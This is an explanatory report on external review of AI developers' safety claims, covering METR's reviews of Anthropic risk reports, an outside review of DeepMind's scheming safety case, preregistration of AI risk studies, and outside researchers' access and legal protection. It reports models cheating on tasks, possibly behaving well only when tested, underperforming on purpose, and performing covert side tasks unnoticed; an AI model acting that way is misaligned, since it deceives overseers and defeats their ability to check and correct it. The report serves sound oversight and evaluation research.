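In the second row, METR accepted Anthropic's premise and its conclusion, but was unsure that the conclusion followed from the premise. Anthropic had privately sent METR more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used the model. METR found this helpful, but said it still needed evidence from outside the company to conclude that the risk was very low.

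### What the review changed

METR began the review on 6 March 2026. It sent Anthropic an itemised list of its disagreements on 25 March and a full draft on 14 April, then delivered two finished versions on 27 April. It published both on 8 May, nine weeks after the review began (METR, 2026).

The updated version assumed that Anthropic would tell readers that one employee had never directly answered, and that it would describe the software improvements as "modest", because the survey had asked only about modest ones. METR removed one significant and one minor issue on that basis. The other objections to the survey remained because a better description would not fix them. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either an option such as "under 1%" or letting people write in a percentage.

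Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information from the review and a general right to veto its publication. According to METR, it did neither. METR could have told readers about any redactions, and Anthropic let it say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. These terms protect well against a secret veto but less well against a reviewer who softens criticism to avoid a veto. METR's criticisms in this review were not soft.

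METR said it wanted to limit Anthropic's rights to redactions in future, but the change took a while. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic still had a veto over their review of its August report. They called the review relatively lightweight. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms set before Anthropic decided to give METR access like an employee's.

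### Two reviews of sabotage risk

METR's other two reviews of this period concerned sabotage, which here means an AI system acting against its developer's wishes in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might spoil safety research or hide a weakness in code that a future model could exploit. METR agreed with Anthropic in October 2025 that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4, and in March 2026 that it was "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6.

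The March review took about four weeks, compared with almost ten for the 2025 review. Anthropic shared its report on 11 February, and METR sent a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic's revised report of 3 March led METR to remove two significant and six minor issues from the review, which it published on 12 March (METR, 2026). Before publication, METR rephrased one passage to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training, and said this did not affect any major conclusion.

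The reviewers had similar doubts both times. Anthropic had tested how its models behaved in artificial scenarios, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. In 2025 METR thought Opus 4 might do this almost by instinct, without writing down any reasoning that a monitor could read. By March METR had itself found more misbehaviour. In one set of its experiments, it caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with 5 for the previous model. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and different ways of detecting cheating for the two models. But if Anthropic's tests missed this kind of misbehaviour, they could also have missed more serious kinds.

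Private exchanges also helped, though sometimes awkwardly. After publishing results on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, Anthropic privately told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undiscovered problems.

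METR also made a mistake. Anthropic's sabotage report relied on the same survey of 16 employees, and in March METR criticised the company for overstating the result. But METR accepted that all five dissenting employees had changed their answers, and learned only during the later review that one of them had never directly answered. A careful reviewer missed the error the first time, which is a good reason to review important evidence more than once.

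METR also came to depend more on evidence from outside the reports. In 2025 it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the internal use of Opus 4 based on the report's evidence and reasoning. In March 2026 METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May it found the evidence in the report inadequate. The May review covered a different risk, so the trend is not clear-cut, but it is what one would expect if models were improving faster than the methods for showing they are safe.

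### A review with little help from the developer

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of causing severe harm through scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

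*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of this argument. The six reviewers came from an AI governance taskforce, a university and a research organisation.

The reviewers had little help from DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer worked about a day a week for three months, and together they put in roughly four months of one person's work.

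Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering that breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence and then searches for "defeaters", reasons to doubt any of them. The reviewers first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns. They worked out for themselves how the model might cause severe harm, went through the argument step by step, and weighed how strongly each test result supported its claim. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case did not justify using the model. They set out to show that the system was unsafe because people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that they are right, and the reviewers wanted to offset this.

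Many of the gaps that Barrett and colleagues found were in the basic definitions. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It was unclear whether the case covered only the model or also the tools and memory that people might connect to it. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, with roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also did not say what new behaviour would make the case invalid, even though developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the case assumed the model lacked.

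The team also disputed the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause such harm unless they are extremely good at avoiding detection. Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents in which nobody needed to be stealthy to do serious damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent mistaken orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

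CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss falls below the team's own $1 billion threshold. Accidents are also an imperfect guide to sabotage. Companies make so many software changes that a few go disastrously wrong by chance, but a saboteur has to find a change that will do the damage and get it approved. Still, DeepMind's claim as written was too strong, and DeepMind had offered little evidence for it beyond an analogy with human employees.

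Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini was not exceptionally stealthy on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack this ability in real use. DeepMind also had not ruled out that the model did badly on purpose.

Some of this criticism is harsh on DeepMind, because the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it as exploratory research, and they applied the stricter standard for a release decision. Barrett and colleagues praised the safety case as unusually explicit and said its shortcomings reflected the state of the field. But it is a real defect in a safety case if readers cannot tell what decision it supports.

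Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state a safety case's purpose, define the harm and the system it covers, say how long it remains valid and identify its weakest parts. If some evidence has to stay secret, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Reviewers should work out the main dangers before they read the developer's list, so that they don't just adopt the developer's view of the problem. Barrett and colleagues also tried a formal method of weighing evidence. They report that it clarified their thinking but that its outputs were not directly useful.

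The two styles of review found different kinds of fault, and a good review would look for both. METR used its private access to discover facts that other outsiders could not have known, such as the missing survey answer and the training pressure. Without that access, Barrett's team concentrated on what DeepMind had failed to define or justify.

### When to review, and how many reviewers to use

A late review has a major advantage because it can use evidence from people's use of the model, as METR did in its reviews of March and May 2026. But this evidence exists only because the developer exposed the public to the model before anyone outside had finished checking whether it was safe. It is also less useful when the danger comes from a newer model that the developer is using only internally. METR noted that its May review did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, so the review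 was already out of date in one important respect when it appeared.

An early review could influence the release, but the reviewer would have less evidence. METR said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic about automated research if it had had to rely only on the original report. If METR had reviewed that report before the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic would have had to choose between delaying the model to collect better evidence and releasing it over a reviewer's objection. This is an argument for early review, because a company facing that choice has a strong reason to design a better survey. Early review is hard to schedule, though, because METR's three reviews up to May 2026 took between four and ten weeks. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether reviews could be faster or whether reviewers should join earlier in development.

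Several reviewers could cover more areas of expertise than one. METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and few organisations could assess those and the automation of AI research equally well. Several reviewers can also check one another, as long as they form their views separately before comparing notes. Barrett and colleagues recommend this within a single team, and the same reasoning applies between teams. However, using several reviewers makes more work for the developer's staff and gives more people access to secrets. A company with three reviews might also quote only the most favourable, so each reviewer needs to be free to publish.

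Publishing disagreements matters because a one-line verdict can mislead. After the May review, a company could truthfully write in a press release that "METR agrees that the risk is very low" without mentioning that METR found the evidence inadequate. Separate grades for agreement and rigour make such an omission harder to hide. They also let a reviewer disagree about one claim while accepting another, as METR did in November over whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold.

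In the March review, METR marked some objections as resolved by private correspondence. One was about why Opus 4.6 refused fewer safety research tasks than earlier models. METR reported only that Anthropic had explained the cause, so readers have to trust that the explanation was good. Private answers are sometimes unavoidable, but they give a developer less reason to explain itself publicly.

The basic weakness remains under all of these choices, because a reviewer mostly judges evidence that the developer chose to produce. METR could criticise Anthropic's survey as too small and badly worded only after Anthropic had run it. A reviewer can ask for more evidence, and METR often got it. A reviewer can also bring its own test results, which METR needed to reach a conclusion about Opus 4.6. But if a company has never studied a danger, its reviewer has no results to criticise and may not think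 to ask for any. METR's study of AI agents inside four companies is a different exercise because the outsiders set the question.

### Compared with journal peer review

In ordinary peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to two or three specialists, who advise the editor to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. The reviewers usually stay anonymous and seldom examine the raw data. In many fields their reports remain private.

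METR's reviews were better than journal peer review in several respects. The reviewers could question the people who had done the work, read internal documents and publish detailed criticisms. Few journal referees would have seen the original questionnaire or found out that one respondent had not answered the main question.

The review of Anthropic's February report had no equivalent of a journal editor, who chooses the referees and can refuse to publish a paper until its authors fix the problems. Anthropic had published the report before METR finished reviewing it. Authors can take a rejected paper to another journal, but they still have to persuade someone to publish it. Anthropic did not need METR's approval for its report or its model. It could also veto the review, whereas a scientific author has no right to suppress a referee's report to the editor.

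Peer reviewers miss many errors, so peer review has never been science's main protection against them. Scientists find many mistakes only when another laboratory repeats the experiment and gets a different result. Outsiders can rarely repeat a developer's studies, and nobody can repeat the survey of Anthropic's staff without Anthropic's permission.

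## Study protocols fixed before the results are known

A reviewer who sees a study's design before the study begins can get a bad question changed while that is still easy. The Frontier Model Forum says reviews of method are most valuable at this early stage. Preregistration, which means recording a study's question, method and analysis before anyone knows the results, makes such a review possible. It also leaves a dated record to compare with the published report. Drug researchers have had a public registry for this, ClinicalTrials.gov, since 2000. Psychologists took up the practice later, in response to a crisis in which teams repeated a large set of published experiments and got significant results in only 36% of them. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that researchers who test AI agents should also preregister their studies.

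### Which choice each method removes

Preregistration makes it hard to change the question, measure or analysis after seeing the data. The developer can still register a poor design or publish nothing.

A registered report closes both of these gaps. A journal sends the plan to reviewers before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow it. Later changes have to be minor and need the editor's approval. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. A developer's risk report doesn't go through a journal, but an outside reviewer could do the journal's job by agreeing the design of a survey before the developer sends it out. The developer would also have to promise to publish the result.

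Reporting checklists limit what a developer can leave out. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with human experts' scores. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added the experts' scores. Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though on one test the experts had taken a harder version, which makes the model look better by comparison. Under STREAM, Google would have had to include this comparison or explain its absence. But a checklist doesn't improve the test itself, so a developer could score well on STREAM by describing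 a useless study fully and honestly.

### Ten chances of a reassuring result

Suppose a model is dangerous, and its developer has a test with a 5% chance of wrongly giving a reassuring result. The developer tries ten variants of the test, with different prompts, settings and scoring rules. If each variant has the same 5% error rate and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrongly reassuring is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 20 variants, it is about 64%. A developer that reports only a reassuring variant will appear to have used a test that is wrong 5% of the time.

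Variants of the same test tend to fail together, so the true figure for ten of them would probably be between 5% and 40%. However, 5% is a generous assumption. The imagined study of 80 novices would miss a real improvement from 20% to 35% about two-thirds of the time, and registering it in advance would not change that. A protocol therefore has to justify the sample size as well as state it.

Trying many variants is tempting because another run of an AI experiment can take seconds and cost pennies, whereas another trial with human volunteers takes months. Vaccaro simulated the problem with a study of anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull a later estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could even have picked three models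 that agreed and presented them as a check on one another.

Something similar can happen by accident in risk research. OpenAI tested its o3 model on questions about faults in virology experiments, using a version of the test in which the model picks a single correct answer. o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran the harder version that it recommends, in which the model must pick every correct answer. There o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the choice of answer format determined whether readers saw an improvement. Reed and colleagues point out that SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so this is not evidence that OpenAI chose the easier version to hide a gain.

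### What a protocol has to fix

A protocol for an AI risk study needs to settle at least seven things.

| Item | What the protocol states | What a developer could do if it is left open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and which safeguards are on | Test a version that refuses, and report low ability |
| Effort spent drawing out abilities | Prompts, tools, staff time and computing budget | Stop trying once the score looks comfortable |
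| Attempts | Tries per task, and whether the best or the average counts | Report the average when one success would be enough to do harm |
| Scoring | The marking scheme, the markers and how they settle disagreements | Tighten the definition of success after reading the answers |
| Exclusions | How to treat refusals, crashes and missing answers | Drop awkward cases one at a time |
| Threshold | Which results count as alarming, reassuring or inconclusive | Move the line once the score is in |
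| Consequence | What the developer will do in each case | Cross the line and carry on |

Elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities, is the hardest item to fix in advance. If testers make little effort, a low score reflects their lack of effort more than the model's abilities. But if they keep improving their prompts on the same questions, they may end up with prompts that work only on those questions. *Best Practice*, guidance issued in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends splitting the questions into separate sets. Testers use a handful to explore and typically 70–80% to tune their prompts and settings. The remaining 20–30%, which they must not look at while tuning, are for the final result. Testers also record each change, the reason for it and its effect.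 A developer could register this procedure and a tuning budget without knowing what the final prompt will be.

A threshold should define which results count as reassuring, because a study can easily fail to find a danger. In the virus study, the protocol might treat a result as reassuring only if the whole 95% interval for the model's effect lies below 10 percentage points. The imagined result, an interval from −4 to +34, would then be inconclusive, and the developer could not present it as a finding of "no significant increase". McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a threshold for a whole set of tests. Before testing starts, the developer tells the British and American government institutes that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model improves novices' performance by 30 points or more.

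Deciding in advance what happens when a result crosses a threshold matters as much as setting the threshold. When Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly too high on one set of research tasks for Anthropic to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, the company turned to its staff survey. A protocol could have named the survey as the next step and specified beforehand which answers would settle the question.

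### The staff survey as a protocol

In a registered version of Anthropic's survey, the company might list all the technical employees who have used the model for at least 20 hours and draw names at random. The survey's title and headings would be neutral. Each person would read the definition of a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher and restate it in a sentence, to reveal misunderstandings that could push the estimate up or down. They would then write down the percentage chance that the model would meet the definition after three months of modest improvements, or pick from narrow bands that start at "under 1%".

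The first answers are the main outcome. Everyone then gets the same scripted follow-up questions, and the company publishes any revised answers beside the originals. A missing answer counts as missing. The protocol also states which conclusion the company hopes to support, for example that fewer than one in 20 of these employees put the chance above 10%.

If first answers had been the main outcome of the real survey, the headline result would have been that 5 of 16 employees (31%, with a 95% interval from roughly 11% to 59%) did not give the reassuring answer. Anthropic could still have published its explanation for the five, but readers would have seen it as an addition to the result.

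Even a unanimous survey of 16 people shows little. If a share *p* of the staff are worried, the chance that 16 randomly chosen employees are all unworried is (1 − *p*)^16, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%. So if none of the 16 is worried, the 95% upper bound on the share of worried staff is about 17%, or one employee in six. Lowering the bound to 5% takes a survey of 59 people with none worried, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. These figures assume random selection from a much larger group. A developer with only a few hundred suitable employees could ask them all.

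The 17% is a limit on how many employees might hold an opinion, and neither it nor the other figures give the probability that the model has the ability. If 299 employees have barely tested the model, they can all be wrong. The judgment of one dissenter who has spent a month giving it week-long research tasks may be better evidence than the rest combined. The company could use a good survey to learn what its staff believe, but it would have to test the model on week-long research tasks to find out whether it can do them.

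### What happened in medicine

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and food supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. The trial teams had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

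Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main measure at the end, almost half might have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

This does not prove that registration caused the fall. Registration began for all these trials at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left a new treatment less room to help, and the institute had become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin tested some rival explanations and found, for instance, that the later trials did not involve tougher comparisons, since about the same share used a placebo (64%, compared with 60% before). But they say that their study cannot establish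 a cause.

Comparing registered and unregistered trials avoids the problem of dates. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favourable main results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). The gap is wider in psychology, where a study described in *Preregistration in practice* found positive results in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary papers. Registration may not explain all of these differences, because careful researchers may be more likely to register, and some may save the format for ideas they doubt. Still, the different kinds of evidence agree, and the 12 trials with a benefit on another measure show how the effect could arise. It is reasonable to believe that registration prevents some false positive findings, though the size of the effect is unknown.

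Registration is much less effective when nobody checks it. Researchers often register one main outcome and publish another, which is called outcome switching. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a review of earlier studies, reports a median of 31% of trials with such discrepancies, though the rate in individual studies ranged from 0% to 100%. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* reports a similar rate among trials registered in advance with a clear main outcome (130 of 389). In about half of those 130, the paper omitted the registered outcome or no longer labeled it as the main one.

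Some of these changes probably had good reasons, but readers rarely learn that a change was made. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that 23 of 101 trials had switched their main outcome, and none of the 23 papers mentioned it. The switch favoured a significant result in 6 of the 16 cases where its effect could be judged, so switching doesn't always help the researchers.

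The *COMPare* project tried to correct the record on 58 misreported trials by writing to the journals that had published them. Some editors said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the papers had added an average of 5.4 outcomes that were not in the original plans. One response said that specifying outcomes in advance was "not an altar at which to worship", but the medical reporting rules already allow changes as long as the paper declares them. If independent journals are this relaxed about undeclared changes, a developer that publishes its own report is unlikely to be stricter with itself. Someone outside the company would need to compare the protocol with the report and be free to publish the differences.

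### The AI standards so far

The July 2026 guidance is the closest thing to an international standard for testing AI models. Its glossary calls preregistration best practice and describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments before testers start setting up the model. The guidance also tells evaluators to run several trials of each question, keep full logs, record the model version and report the uncertainty in their results.

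Its scope is narrow, however. The Australian Government's short summary, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), lists exclusions including tests of AI agents, tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something harmful. The guidance doesn't cover the interpretation of results either. So it would help a tester run a multiple-choice virology exam, but it wouldn't apply to the study of 80 novices or the survey of Anthropic's staff. It is also written for third-party evaluators rather than developers. The network plans further guidance with particular attention to agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

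STREAM is aimed at developers' own reports and comes closer to what a protocol needs. Under one criterion, developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they had registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Reed and colleagues looked for such statements in the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. None gave concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions or fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities.

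Three reports from one season are weak evidence of developers' practice now, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. They also acknowledge that Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests and that OpenAI had set "indicative thresholds" internally. But readers had no account of how several results together would have led to a different verdict. Since developers weigh many kinds of evidence at once, Reed and colleagues suggest that they publish a non-binding list of results that would signal a higher risk. A developer could still change its mind, but readers could see that it had. This seems a sensible compromise for an overall judgement, but it is too weak for a single survey or trial, where the developer can commit to one analysis in advance.

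### Objections and possible replies

Much of the best safety research starts when someone notices something odd in a transcript that no protocol could have anticipated. Preregistration allows this kind of work as long as researchers label it as exploratory and, if the finding matters, test it again in a registered study. They can also register in stages. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends registering the plan for developing the prompts first, and the final experiment once the prompts work. Vaccaro would let researchers adjust a study after a pilot if they had written down the rule beforehand, such as switching to harder questions if the model gets more than 90% right.

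Plans also go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as broken software or a question that turns out to have two correct answers. An amendment log records each change, its date, the reason for it and whether anyone had seen results by then. The original protocol stays available beside the log, so readers can distinguish a corrected question from a threshold that someone changed after seeing the scores.

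Frequent model releases, which developers might cite as a reason not to preregister studies, are a good opportunity to do so, because nobody can tune a test to a model that does not exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) turned this idea into a procedure in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. Researchers finish their method on current models, register it, and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

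To test the procedure, the researchers used two tasks where they knew there was no effect. In one, models judged whether people had written a set of scientific reviews from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available. The researchers tried 11 set-ups on 20 models. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model about 73% of the time. In the preregistered part of the study, the false effect disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

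That leaves roughly a quarter of the false effects in place. A developer also can't answer a question about its current model by testing a later one. But it could register one protocol for a series of models before it finishes training the next one. Because developers can test early versions of a model long before release, the protocol would need to define the versions it covers, precisely enough for an outsider to check.

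A developer can register a protocol that contains dangerous details by sealing those parts. The number of novices, the threshold and the analysis reveal nothing dangerous, so the developer can publish them and seal only the test questions. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a language-model study on a harmless subject, shows how sealing works. The researchers registered their protocol under an embargo at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026 and recorded the file's SHA-256 hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct a long document from the hash alone. An approved reviewer who later receives the file can therefore confirm that it is the one the researchers sealed.

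A sealed protocol is worth very little, though, if no outsider opens it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, adopt a rule to address this. Researchers would publish their materials when it is safe to do so and show them to a confidential panel when it is not. If even the panel could not see the evidence, a paper could mention the result as background but could not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold. This rule would be hard on developers with real secrets, but it would give them a good reason to find a reviewer they trust.

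Sealing also makes selective reporting easier. A developer could file ten protocols, run all ten studies and unseal only the one with the reassuring result. This would bring back the 40% problem, and the chosen study would have an official timestamp. To prevent this, the registry should publish the number of protocols each developer has filed, even while their contents are secret, and set a date by which the developer must report what happened to each. Abandoned studies would stay on the list, marked as such.

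The registry cannot show whether a developer ran studies before filing anything. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried and whether the early results had shaped their hypotheses. A developer could lie about this, but it would be making a specific, dated statement that its own logs could disprove and that several of its employees would probably know was false.

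## Access for researchers outside the company

Outside researchers can choose their own questions and register their own protocols, but only if they can get access to the system they want to study, and developers control most forms of access.

### Six levels of access

| Level | Question it helps to answer | What could leak or be misused | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | What can a member of the public get the product to do? | Little that other customers couldn't get | Open to anyone who accepts the terms, until the developer closes the account |
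| Protected research account | Do the safeguards hold against a determined attacker? | Working ways around the safeguards | The developer |
| Model without its usual safeguards | What could the model do for someone who got past them? | Dangerous instructions, or help with a real attack | The developer, for testers it has chosen |
| Retraining | What abilities could further training bring out? | Data and methods that strip out safeguards | The developer, unless it has published the model |
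| Internal workings | Is the model hiding an ability or its reasons for acting? | Design secrets and, at worst, the model itself | The developer, unless it has published the model |
| Usage records | What harm happens in everyday use? | Private conversations and business secrets | The developer or, for some large platforms, a regulator |

In the imagined virus study, novices with ordinary accounts would mostly get refusals, and limits on the number of requests might keep the sample too small to show anything. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to avoid the refusals. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse, and it can switch off the separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. But a malicious tester could use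 such a version to plan a cyberattack, so the developer has good reason to be careful about who gets it.

Retraining a model, usually called fine-tuning, can bring out abilities that no prompt reveals. This matters most for models that customers can retrain. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned, anyone with the hardware can retrain the model or study its internal workings, and the developer no longer decides who does.

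Access to a model's internal workings can also make rare behaviour measurable. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90), yet a million such requests from the public would produce it about 100 times. If the developer shares the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, the tester can calculate the chance of that answer directly. But an outsider can use the same probabilities to work out secrets such as the model's size.

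Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the risks of giving outside testers access with precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything a tester does, and tools that let testers examine a model without its weights leaving the developer's servers. Their argument is persuasive for dishonest testers, but thieves who target honest testers are harder to stop, as METR found when attackers stole one of its access keys.

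Testers also need time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but in 2025 outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is long enough to run existing tests, but seldom long enough to design new ones or repeat one that failed. The code also calls for "appropriate" access to the model. AEF-1, a December 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on minimum conditions for independent evaluations, calls for "sufficient technical access". Neither specifies which level of access a given question requires, so a developer and an evaluator can both claim to meet the standard while having very different levels of access in mind.

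Researchers need usage records to find out whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, because even complete access to the model would not show this. Developers have rarely shared these records with outsiders.

### Bans, lawsuits and safe harbour

Testing a safeguard looks a lot like attacking it. A researcher who asks a chatbot in 200 different ways how to make a nerve agent, to measure how often it answers, is doing what a terrorist might do and is probably breaking the terms of service. The developer can close the researcher's account and might sue. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from these bans and lawsuits.

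*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford policy brief by Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (February 2025), compared the policies of Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. None of the seven offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Several companies protected people who looked for ordinary security holes, such as a way into someone else's account, but not people who tested whether a model would help build a cyberweapon. Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Researchers who sought permission through access programmes often waited without getting a response.

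According to the brief, account restrictions make researchers reluctant to investigate certain risks. This claim is based on the authors' experience of testing AI systems rather than a count of suspended accounts, so the size of the deterrent is unknown. The comparison was also about a year old when the brief appeared, since it covered models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

Klyman and colleagues propose two protections, one of which is a legal safe harbour. A developer would promise not to sue researchers who follow established rules for reporting flaws. In the United States, this would mainly limit the developer's use of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a section of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. The threat is real. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company argued that the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

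*A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, published by AI as Normal Technology, points out that a company that has promised not to sue researchers can still close their accounts or restrict their requests. A technical safe harbour would prevent this for vetted researchers. It is harder to run than a promise not to sue because the developer has to tell researchers from criminals, either by checking applicants beforehand or by hearing appeals after a suspension. Klyman and colleagues suggest that credible outsiders help with these reviews. Neither protection would cover research that breaks the law or a researcher who publishes a flaw without taking reasonable steps to report it responsibly.

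Some companies have expanded their support for outside research. After seeing an early draft of the paper behind the brief, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic safety research. Anthropic later began paying for "universal" jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards across many dangerous requests. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of serious abuse and safety risks even when they involve no security flaw (OpenAI, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine, its scope includes AI agents that leak data or take forbidden actions on a large scale.

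HackerOne, which runs such reward schemes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* reports that companies adopting it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions. CyberScoop adds that they must support researchers if someone else takes action against them over authorised work. This is a clearer promise than most developers had made by 2024, but each scheme can choose whether to adopt it.

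Reward schemes are a poor substitute for a general safe harbour. They pay only for the kinds of flaws the company has listed, and the list is unlikely to include a chatbot slowly making some users more isolated. A researcher who wants to know how often safeguards fail may also need thousands of failed attempts, and a scheme that rewards one successful jailbreak pays nothing for those.

### Who picks the researchers

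Developers usually choose who joins their access programmes, which Klyman and colleagues say makes favouritism more likely. Researchers who want their access renewed also have a reason to soften their criticism of the company.

Organisations other than model developers can also choose which researchers get access. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that offered academics AI models or computing power in September 2026. Model developers ran six of them. The others were a US public programme that allocates computing time, a group of Connecticut institutions, and schemes at Stanford and the University of Toronto. Toronto awards credits for Anthropic's Claude through its own competition. But credits only buy more use of a model, and don't remove its safeguards or give access to its internal workings.

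Researchers may receive an award and still be unable to start work. Lavinda, the principal investigator on a project at an American university, tracked its award for a 25-seat workspace. University policy required the IT department to review even free AI tools. Lavinda requested a review and received an automatic ticket, but had no substantive reply 18 days later. This is one case, and 18 days is not a long wait by university standards. However, seven of the ten programmes reported no measure of use or results, so their published award numbers could easily overstate how much research they support.

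Choosing people for deeper access is more difficult. According to Princeton CITP, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said at a 2024 workshop that there was no clear way to tell which outside evaluators were trustworthy, and in which areas. A university committee may be good at judging a research proposal but very poor at judging whether the applicant's laptop is secure. An independent panel could reasonably choose the projects, with the developer allowed to object only on stated grounds, such as security. Meta agreed to a similar limit in 2020.

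### The 2020 election project

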